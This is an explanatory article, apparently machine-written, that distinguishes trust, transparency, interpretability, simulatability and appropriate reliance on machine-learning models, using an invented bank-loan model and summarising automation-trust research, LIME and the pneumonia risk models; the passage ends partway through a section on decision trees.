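# Trust, transparency, interpretability, simulatability and appropriate reliance on machine-learning models

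## The five concepts and a small example

Researchers use the terms trust, transparency, interpretability, simulatability and appropriate reliance to describe how people understand a machine-learning model and what they do with its advice. A doctor with a diagnostic program, a judge with a risk score and a programmer with a chatbot must each decide whether to follow a particular output. Each of the five terms describes a different part of that situation. Writers often confuse them, partly because they come from several fields, but a small invented example is enough to show the differences.

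### A model that adds three numbers

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* broadly defines a model as any mathematical construct that takes in data and returns an output. The inputs are its features, and the output for a particular case is its prediction. In machine learning, a program rather than a person adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit past cases with known outcomes. Researchers call the actual outcome of a case the ground truth.

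Take a bank that makes small loans. Its model uses three features of an applicant to estimate, in per cent, the chance that the applicant will repay:

estimate = 50 + 1 × (monthly income in hundreds of dollars) + 3 × (years in current job) − 10 × (late payments in the past two years)

Ana earns 2,000 dollars a month, has held her job for four years and has one late payment. Her estimate is 50 + 20 + 12 − 10 = 72. The bank's rule is to lend at 60 or above, so the model's advice is to lend. (The sum can run past 100 for a well-paid applicant with a steady job. The bank treats anything higher as 100.)

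This is a linear regression, a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Molnar's *Linear Regression* gives the general form as y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + ε. Each x is a feature, and the β multiplying it is its weight. β₀ is the starting value (the 50 above), and ε is the difference between the real outcome and the prediction.

Most models in the news are far larger than this one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for a function that is proprietary. If the bank had bought its formula from a vendor that kept the weights secret, the formula would be a black box to the loan officers, even though its arithmetic is simple. A large neural network remains a black box even if its owner publishes every number in it. Language models,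 the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are networks of that size. They produce text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word should come next after the user's prompt.

### Seeing the parts, predicting the output, reading an explanation

Suppose the bank prints the formula on a card and gives it to its loan officers. The model is now transparent to them because they can see and understand how it works. They know, for example, that a late payment subtracts ten points and a year in the job adds three. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) treats transparency as the opposite of a black box and considers it at the level of the whole model, its parts and its training method.

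Simulatability is a person's ability to work out what a model will output for a given input. Marek, an officer with the card, can work out that the model will give Ana 72 before the screen shows it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured this ability by asking people to guess a model's prediction and recording how far off they were. If Marek overlooks the late payment and guesses 82, his simulation error is 10.

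People who can see the parts of a model this size can usually predict its output too, but one ability doesn't guarantee the other. With 300 features, the bank could still print every weight, and anyone could look up how many points a late payment takes off, but nobody would have time to add up a score by hand while the customer waited. Lipton uses this point to argue against calling linear models inherently interpretable, since one with enough features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Conversely, an officer who has watched a secret formula score thousands of applicants may guess its next output to within a few points without ever having seen a weight.

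Interpretability is the umbrella term for the ways of making a model understandable to people. It covers both transparency and post-hoc explanations, which give information about a prediction after it is made and need not show how the model computed it. Carla earns 1,500 dollars a month, has been in her job for a year and has two late payments. Her estimate is 50 + 15 + 3 − 20 = 48, and the bank refuses her. If the refusal letter gives the late payments as the reason, the explanation is faithful, because the model did subtract 20 points for them.

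Now suppose the formula is secret, and a consultant builds a second model to imitate it. In this town, people who often change jobs tend to live near the station, so the second model uses applicants' addresses to reproduce most of the refusals. Carla's letter now cites her address as the reason for her refusal, although the formula doesn't use addresses. Rudin warns that an explanation model can match a black box's predictions almost perfectly while using completely different features. Carla may find the letter perfectly clear and still not understand the model that refused her.

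### Trusting and relying

Trust is the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition that much of the field takes from Lee and See's work on automation. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish the two in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. An officer may do so because her manager orders everyone to follow the score. Another may think highly of the model and still ignore it because she enjoys making up her own mind. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, so the officers' opinion of the formula has no effect on how many of its loans go bad.

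Daniel applies next. He earns 3,000 dollars a month, has worked at the local plant for four years and has never paid late, so the model's estimate for him is 92. Marek does the sum in his head and can explain every point, but he does not know that the plant closes next month. His colleague Ruth has never seen the card and could not say whether the model would output 60 or 95. But she knows about the closure from her brother, who works at the plant, and she would turn the loan down.

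Marek has a transparent model, simulates it without error, trusts it and follows its recommendation to make a bad loan. Understanding how the model computes its score doesn't help him here, because the score leaves out a relevant fact. Ruth makes a better decision on this application without understanding the model at all. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" cases for situations in which human judgment correctly identifies an algorithm's error, and describes them as relatively uncommon.

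Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and doing so because one can tell the difference. An officer who follows an accurate model every time will mostly be right, but Raees and Papangelis would call that mere compliance. Ruth would not be relying appropriately either if she had refused Daniel out of a general dislike of computers.

### Advice and revision

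To study reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have done without the model. They usually use the judge-advisor system, a procedure from psychology. A participant commits to an answer on a case, sees the model's advice, and then keeps or changes that answer. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a step-by-step procedure of this kind.

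The initial estimate is needed to tell how much the model's prediction changed an officer's answer. Suppose an officer's final estimate for Ana is 70, close to the model's 72. The officer may have started at 40 and moved a long way, or started at 70 and not moved at all. The initial estimate must also be free of the model's influence, which is hard to ensure. In a pilot study where participants estimated apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who had seen a simple formula gave initial estimates closer to the model's predictions before seeing them. The researchers suspected that participants had learned the formula's weights from earlier apartments, so in the main experiment they collected every initial estimate before mentioning the model.

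The details vary with the task. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used yes-or-no decisions, and participants received advice only when it contradicted their answer, because none of the ten students in a pre-study had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), the advice came through conversation. The 572 participants stated how they would split a possible £97 lottery win with a charity, discussed it with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, and then decided. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed behaviour where real money was at stake.

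When answers are numbers, the standard measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

If a loan officer first puts Ana's chance of repaying at 52%, sees the model's estimate of 72% and settles on 60%, the officer's weight of advice is |60 − 52| / |72 − 52| = 8/20 = 0.4. A value of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, 0.5 that she averaged it with her own estimate, and 1 that she adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports similar average weights in a forecasting experiment, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

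The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, and it is unstable when the two are close, so the forecasting study dropped gaps of less than five units. The absolute values also hide direction, so an officer who reacts to the model's 72 by moving from 52 down to 44 also gets 0.4. Averages can mislead too, because ten officers who each move 40% of the way have the same mean as four who adopt the advice outright and six who ignore it. With this problem in mind, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

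### When following the advice helps

Weight of advice measures how far people move toward the advice, but judging whether they should have moved requires the ground truth. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as Marek did with Daniel's loan, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu trace over-reliance to people overrating the system or underrating themselves, and under-reliance to the opposite.

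The bank wants complementary performance, in which an officer and the model together do better than either does alone. Campagner and colleagues state this as two inequalities. The final decision must be more likely to be correct than the human's own judgment, and also more likely to be correct than the model's. Suppose an officer and the model each judge the same 100 applications separately.

| Who is right | Applications |
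|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the model | 20 |
| Only the officer | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

Alone, the officer gets 70 decisions right and the model gets 80. The example assumes that the officer keeps her decision when the model agrees with it. If she rejects right advice u times out of 20 and accepts wrong advice o times out of 10, the pair gets 60 + (20 − u) + (10 − o) = 90 − u − o decisions right. They beat the model only if u + o is below 10. An officer who always follows the model has u = 0 and o = 10, so she ties with it. One who rejects right advice 8 times and accepts wrong advice 6 times gets 76 right with the model's help, more than she would alone but fewer than the model would alone. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that in most empirical studies up to then, the AI alone also did much better than the human and AI together, and that researchers blamed under-reliance and over-reliance.

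Any gain over the model has to come from the row of 10 applications that only the officer gets right. If the model's mistakes all fell on applications that the officer also got wrong, she would have nothing to add. In discussing trust, Lipton similarly suggests that it may matter which cases a model gets right, as well as how often it is right.

Appropriate reliance does not guarantee complementary performance either. When a question has many possible answers, as in diagnosis, a person can reject a wrong suggestion and then give a different wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that this rejection still counts as appropriate under the usual definition, even though the diagnosis is still wrong.

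### Stated confidence

The model's 72 for Ana is also a statement of confidence. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often things turn out that way: of all the applicants with an estimate of about 72, about 72 in 100 should repay. If only 55 do, the model is overconfident. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and it leaves open which 28 of the 100 will default. It can also coexist with uselessness. At a bank where 80% of all applicants repay, a model that outputs 80 for everyone is perfectly calibrated and gives the officers no way to choose between them. (Trust calibration, despite the name, is about people: it is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do.)

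A language model may give users no confidence score, or only a phrase such as "I am 60% confident". Passi and colleagues report that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs of its accuracy. They also point out that most research on appropriate reliance assumes that each output is either fully right or fully wrong, and that somebody knows which. That assumption fits a prediction about whether someone will repay a loan, but not a chatbot's half-correct summary of a contract.

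### The assumed chain

Much of the case for interpretable models has rested on the idea that these concepts go together. The description of Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, for example, states that an explanation increases trust in the decision and in the model. Lipton found papers that called interpretability a prerequisite for trust, but he doubted that they had defined trust. If trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, a good enough accuracy record should produce it, and interpretability would serve no purpose. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call it a "common intuition" that transparency lets users notice when a model is making a mistake.

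Together, the assumptions form a chain in which transparency produces understanding, understanding produces trust, trust produces reliance, and reliance produces better decisions. The last link fails in Marek's case, but he is invented, and one bad loan would not refute a general tendency. The chain is a hypothesis about what people usually do, and experiments can test each link separately. They can check whether people who see the weights predict the output better, whether those people then trust the model more, and whether that trust makes them rely more on its advice. The last link is the most demanding, because people would have to move towards the advice when it is right and hold back when it is wrong.

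## Trust and reliance in studies of automation, 1987 to 2004

Researchers tested parts of this chain well before machine learning was common, in studies of people who supervise automatic machinery. A control-room operator, for example, watches an automatic controller and must decide when to leave it alone and when to take over. In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that this decision depends on the operator's trust in the machine, and that this trust can be calibrated, meaning brought into line with what the machine can do.

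Muir based the theory on research into trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described trust as three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that people will perform their roles competently, and that they will put others' interests before their own when duty requires it. _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_ (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report, applies Muir's version to the cockpit. A pilot who trusts the automation expects it to work the same way every time, to do its tasks correctly, and to carry out whatever the pilot hands over to it.

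### Faults in a simulated plant

Muir tested these ideas with Neville Moray, who also supervised John Lee's doctorate. Their experiments used simulated pasteurization plants. Lee and Moray's plant processed orange juice, and operators could run each of its three controllers automatically or by hand. The researchers introduced faults that made the equipment depart from its settings. With a fault of 35%, an operator who set a flow of 100 units might get 65 or 135. Some faults were brief, and others continued from trial to trial.

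In the first of the four experiments that John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports, a fault did not do all its damage to trust at once. Its effect spread over several trials. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the pattern, which Raeth and Reising restate. With the coefficients rounded, it is:

trust now = 0.57 × (trust last time) − 0.74 × (fault now) + 0.30 × (fault last time) + 0.062 × (performance now) − 0.013 × (performance last time)

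Trust runs from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage of the best the plant and its operator could achieve. The fault term is coded from 0 to 4, where 0 is no fault, 1 is a 15% fault and 4 is a 35% fault. Each step lasts about six minutes.

Suppose that performance stays at 80%, although a real fault would usually lower it, at least at first. Without faults, trust settles at 9.1. A 35% fault lasting one step lowers it to 6.2. Once the fault ends, trust rises to 8.6, then 8.8, and approaches its old level more and more slowly. If the fault continues instead, trust keeps falling and levels off at about 5. Trust has inertia because more than half of the previous rating (0.57) carries over into the next one.

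Real operators' trust recovered less than the equation predicted. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), the review that gave the field its standard definition of trust, report that trust did not recover fully when the automation improved. They suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automatic controller working, so they had little chance to learn that it was reliable again. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, summarize Lee and Moray's finding that continuous faults lowered trust but not production, apparently because operators learned to compensate by doing extra work.

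Lee and See cite experiments, including Muir and Moray's, in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, for which operators could develop a control strategy. When one controller in the plant failed, operators kept their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

### Trust against self-confidence

Lee's second experiment asked how well trust predicted what operators did. On its own it was not enough, because an operator who doubts the controller may doubt their own skill even more. Lee and Moray's 1994 equation therefore makes the use of automatic control depend on the difference between the two:

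automatic use now = φ × (automatic use last time) + A × (trust − self-confidence) + B × (individual bias) + random variation

Here φ, A and B are weights, and the bias is an operator's general tendency to favour or avoid automation. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the heater controller at 70 out of 100, but one rates her skill at manual control at 40 and the other rates his at 90. Trust minus self-rated skill is +30 for her and −20 for him, so the equation predicts that she will use automatic control more, although they trust the machine equally.

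A model of this form accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the three controllers. In a third experiment, Lee replicated the result with different faults and found that the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation. These results strongly support a connection between trust and reliance. They are weaker evidence that trust causes reliance, because nobody assigned operators a level of trust, and the faults that lowered their trust also gave them a direct reason to take over. Raeth and Reising also point out that the equation gives trust and self-confidence equal weight, which may not be accurate for everyone.

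Results from other settings also suggest that self-confidence matters. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well as they did.

Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, compared automation with human partners. Some participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust predicted delegation in both cases, but more weakly when people thought the partner was human. One possible reason is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but carry it alone with a machine.

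### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) drew on accidents and experiments to divide the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor the system poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who will work with it, leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine does not cover. They argue that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

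Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. Lee and See report that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, who studied paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. One operator she quotes used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable once computerization had removed those signs.

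Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal hours. Over 100,000 hours, it will signal 99 of the 100 faults and give 999 false alarms. About ten out of eleven alarms are then false, although the device's error rates are low, and an operator who starts to ignore it is responding to the false alarms they have experienced.

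The crew's failure to correct the *Royal Majesty*'s course also illustrates automation bias, the tendency to give an automated aid more authority than other sources of information. It was an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the system has not alerted them. The bias can also produce errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice without checking it against other evidence.

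Workload makes people more likely to miss failures of automation. Lee and See report that people whose only job was to monitor automation caught almost all of its failures, but that people who also had other tasks and used a highly reliable system missed many. Two repeat experiments, one with highly experienced pilots and another with infrequent faults, gave the same result. In a flight simulation, taking over the monitoring of the engines for ten minutes made participants much better at detecting later failures of the automation.

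Moray argued that people who miss automation failures are not necessarily complacent. Checking takes time, and if failures are rare enough, even the best schedule of checks will miss a few. In one condition of an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to identify complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures, and people who scored low detected only 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect if the questionnaire worked.

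### Choosing a definition

Many of these findings seemed to conflict, and Lee and See thought this was partly because researchers meant different things by "trust". Some meant an expectation about what another party would do. Others meant an intention to depend on that party, the act of depending, or the vulnerability that follows.

The most widely used definition of trust came from research on organizations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. Lee and See also included vulnerability in their definition, but they defined trust as an attitude that precedes this willingness.

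Their reason comes from a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. An operator in the plant may believe the heater controller has kept the temperature steady for twenty trials. She evaluates that record favourably, and this attitude is her trust. She then intends to run the heater on automatic, and does so unless an emergency elsewhere takes the time she needs to set it.

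The distinction matters when reliance depends on more than trust. An operator with high self-confidence may trust the controller and still intend to run the heater by hand. If trust were the intention to rely, he would count as distrusting a machine he thinks well of. If trust were the act of relying, asking whether trust leads to reliance would be pointless, because the two would be the same thing. Lee and See's definition separates them, so experiments can test whether one leads to the other.

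Not everyone agrees that people can trust machines. Wischnewski and colleagues adopt Lee and See's definition of trust, but they also describe a stricter usage, in which people merely rely on inanimate objects and can trust only something that they believe has intentions and that they could feel betrayed by. They add that users often treat automated systems as if they were human. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions, but argue that it embodies those of its designers.

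### Why trust guides reliance without determining it

In Lee and See's model, an operator's intention to use automation depends on trust, workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on. Lack of time or a configuration error can still prevent the operator from acting on that intention. Reliance also affects trust, because operators can observe some automation only while it is running. An operator with a slightly better first impression of an automatic pump may therefore try it, see it work and trust it more, while another stays on manual control and never learns what the pump can do.

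The feedback also helps explain why no single level of reliability separates trust from distrust. Some studies found that trust collapses below a certain level of reliability, but Lee and See list estimates of that level at 90%, 70% and 60%. Trust also depends on the timing and consequences of failures and on what operators expect. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

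### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use several measures to describe how well trust matches a system's capability. They are easiest to understand when trust and capability are both scored from 0 to 100, although real questionnaire scores and reliability figures can rarely be compared so directly.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the automation is. If a controller handles 90 out of 100 disturbances correctly, an operator's trust in it should be 90 out of 100. Trust of 98 would be overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust of 60 would be distrust, which can lead to disuse.

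Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator might trust three controllers at 77, 78 and 80 when their capabilities are 60, 80 and 95. Her average trust equals their average capability, so she looks perfectly calibrated overall. But her trust varies by only 3 points while their capability varies by 35, so she will rely on the worst controller almost as readily as on the best.

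Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts each part or mode of a system separately. Suppose a plant's pump controller has a capability of 98 and its heater controller 70. An operator with low functional specificity trusts "the automation" at 84, the average, and so checks the pump too often and the heater too rarely. An operator with high functional specificity would trust the pump controller at near 98 and the heater controller at near 70.

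Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability over time. A controller might have a capability of 95 for nine hours out of ten and fall to 50 in the tenth, when cold juice enters the plant, giving a long-run average of 90.5. If an operator's trust stays at 90, it is close to this average but 40 points too high in the tenth hour, when she most needs to step in.

These distinctions matter because appropriate reliance is made up of individual decisions, and a person needs trust that varies with the case to tell right advice from wrong. The loan officer Marek could have had perfectly calibrated trust in the bank's formula in general and still have approved Daniel's loan, because he could not tell from the formula's average record that it was about to fail for one applicant.

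### Performance, process and purpose

People need information to keep their trust in line with the automation's capability, and Lee and See divide this information into performance, process and purpose. Performance information covers what the automation does, including its record and reliability. Process information covers how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose information covers why its designers built it and what they meant it to do. For a heater controller, these would be a log of past temperatures, a description of the rule that adjusts the steam, and a statement that the designers meant it for juice, not milk.

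The division goes back to Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, and it parallels the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman list as grounds for trusting a person. It also helped Lee and See explain a finding that conflicted with Muir's theory. Research on couples had suggested that trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, and Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. Muir and Moray found nearly the reverse, with faith important at the start. Lee and See argue that trust develops in no fixed order. Muir and Moray's operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of its performance, so they based their early trust on the description.

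Later replications have not clearly supported Muir and Moray. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, recreated the plant using milk and tested 12 students, then ran further experiments with a partly automated car and with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout, including at the start. The first sample was tiny, but the result fits the view that the order depends on circumstances.

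Later work on transparency builds on the idea of process information. Lee and See recommend simplifying algorithms and showing operators understandable intermediate results, much as the bank did when it printed its formula on a card. They also recommend showing past performance, and they tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They had found many cases in which displays raised trust without revealing anything about capability. For example, photographs and a balanced layout made websites more credible, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

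Lee and See also point out that the most capable system may not be the one people use best. They call automation "trustworthy" if it performs efficiently and reliably, and "trustable" if it lets people judge when to rely on it. Suppose a complex controller acts correctly in 95 situations out of 100, and its operators notice and fix only one of the five errors. Together they get 96 right. A simpler controller acts correctly in 90, but its errors are easy to spot and its operators fix eight of the ten. If they never interfere with a correct action, they get 98 right. They raise this trade-off as a question for research, and do not claim to know how often the simpler system would do better.

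Lee and See give understanding a more complicated role than the assumed chain does. Operators tend to trust automation whose methods they can follow. But Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex to understand completely. An operator who could foresee everything the plant would do would face no uncertainty and so would not need trust. Wischnewski and colleagues quote an earlier remark that trust requires something between total knowledge and total ignorance, and they treat the right amount of knowledge as an open question.

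Laboratory studies have consistently found that reliability and competence matter most for trust. *Understanding is key*, a study of signalling automation in real use, found instead that understanding was the strongest dimension. This finding concerns what makes people trust a system, which may differ from what makes them trust it to the right degree.

### How later researchers used the idea

Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that compared people's trust with a system's actual capabilities, and found 96. They excluded many medical papers that tried to raise trust regardless of how good the system was, and only two of the 96 came from medicine. None was a field study. Many used tasks that require expertise, such as screening baggage for weapons, but few of these recruited experts.

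The most common way to measure calibration was to check whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. This test is weak because people can pass it while overtrusting both systems, for example by rating their trust at 80 for a system that is right 60% of the time and at 98 for one that is right 90% of the time. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability as the reliability changed, which shows whether the two move together but can miss people who react too much or too little. In 18 papers the researchers defined an ideal amount of reliance and measured departures from it. This comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance, but it measures behaviour, and a person may hand over work to save effort rather than out of trust. Differences like these led to a later objection that researchers have stretched the term "trust calibration" too far.

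Within those limits, the survey found that people generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but often don't distinguish between them sharply enough. Some studies found that people trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little, which is what low resolution would produce. People also judged a system more harshly if its reliability had fallen from 100% to 80% than if it had been 80% all along.

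In several experiments, showing people a system's confidence or updating them on its reliability improved the calibration of their trust, although some displays of uncertainty increased workload. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada showed some participants a cue only when they were relying on the system too much or too little. These participants did better than others who saw the system's performance continuously. Participants who received false reliability figures in other research soon disregarded them and went by what they observed.

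The results for explanations were mixed. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that users given process information of any kind must work out for themselves what a system's inner workings imply about how well it will perform. People differ in knowledge and experience, so an explanation that helps one user spot a weakness may leave another no better able to judge the system.

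## Transparency, interpretability and simulatability told apart, 2016 onwards

In machine learning, the advice to show people how automation works became an argument for interpretable models. By 2016 researchers commonly claimed that making a model interpretable leads users to trust it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that people won't use a model or a prediction they don't trust, and that their trust depends on how well they understand the model's behaviour. They distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use.

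### LIME

"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016) introduced LIME, a program that explains individual predictions of any classifier, meaning a model that sorts cases into categories. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It does this without using the classifier's internal workings.

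Suppose a classifier puts the chance that an online message is about atheism, rather than Christianity, at 0.90. Without the word "Posting" the chance falls to 0.30, and without the word "God" it rises to 0.95. LIME would give "Posting" a weight of about +0.60 and "God" about −0.05, and the user would see the two words as bars pointing in opposite directions. (A real run deletes words in thousands of random combinations.) Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

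L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, and L measures how far g differs from f on the altered copies. π weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and Ω is the complexity of g. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words in the explanation.

The "Posting" example comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on messages from online discussion groups. It sorted 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it was using words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier got only 57.3% right. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers who compared explanations from the two were good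 at picking the version that would work better in the real world, even though its test accuracy was lower.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked about trust directly. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

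The explanations lowered trust, which was appropriate because the classifier was bad. But every student looked at the same ten pictures twice, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have noticed the snow on a second look without explanations. The study also didn't include a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations lower trust only where they should. Elsewhere in the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues count a rise in trust as a benefit. When an image model mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they write that such an explanation enhances trust even when the answer is wrong.

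LIME's explanations can also be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any case, and it recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty of its own. A user who doubts a prediction may therefore need to doubt the explanation too.

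### The pneumonia models

Researchers in an earlier medical project also trusted a model less after reading it. In the mid-1990s, a group of US institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a relative of linear regression that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor. A less accurate system produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying.

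*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained why the rule linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule described the data correctly, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients like those who had survived because they were admitted.

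The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive care, so a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with a logistic regression model. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could find its weight for asthma and change it.

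Caruana and colleagues then trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and g puts the outcome on a scale where the contributions add up. The model used 46 features and ten pairs, so a doctor could look through all of it as 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. The asthma pattern appeared again, and a doctor could remove it by redrawing one graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason.

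Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model would be good for a health insurer. It predicts well who will die under the care that patients now receive, which is what an insurer wants to know. A doctor deciding on treatment needs to know what would happen without that care. The model's accuracy on past patients would not reveal that it is trustworthy for the insurer but dangerous for the doctor.

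The pneumonia project is good evidence that transparency helps experts find faults in a model before anyone uses it. But the people who found this fault knew medicine and had time to study the model, so the same benefit may not extend to a doctor looking at one patient's risk score.

### What trust could mean

Whether interpretable models earn trust depends on what "trust" means, and Lipton lists several possibilities. If it means confidence in a model's accuracy, the pneumonia networks deserved the most trust. It could also mean comfort, since a person may feel more at ease with a model they understand even if the understanding serves no purpose. Or it could mean confidence that the model will do well at the real task, which may differ from the one it was trained on. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime so that police chiefs can decide where to send officers. The chiefs may trust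 its forecasts but not trust it to allow for racial bias in the arrest records. Trust could also mean willingness to hand over control, which, as Lipton explains in a later magazine version, has no downside if the model errs only on cases that people also get wrong.

These meanings belong to different parts of the chain. Comfort is an attitude. Accuracy and the pattern of errors are properties of the model, and so part of its trustworthiness. Handing over control is close to reliance. An interpretable model could make doctors more comfortable without improving any decisions, and a researcher who measured only comfort would report that it had increased trust. Lipton also argues that if transparent models predict less well, using them to win doctors' trust in the short term could delay better care.

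### The whole model, its parts and its training

Simulatability is Lipton's strictest sense of transparency. It requires that a person be able to take in the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. He notes that it may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the amount of calculation a single prediction takes.

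A decision tree can be very large even when each prediction takes only a few steps. To make a prediction, you answer a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to a "leaf" that holds the prediction. If each prediction takes ten questions, the tree can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves and 1,023 different questions. With twenty questions per prediction, it can have more than a million leaves.

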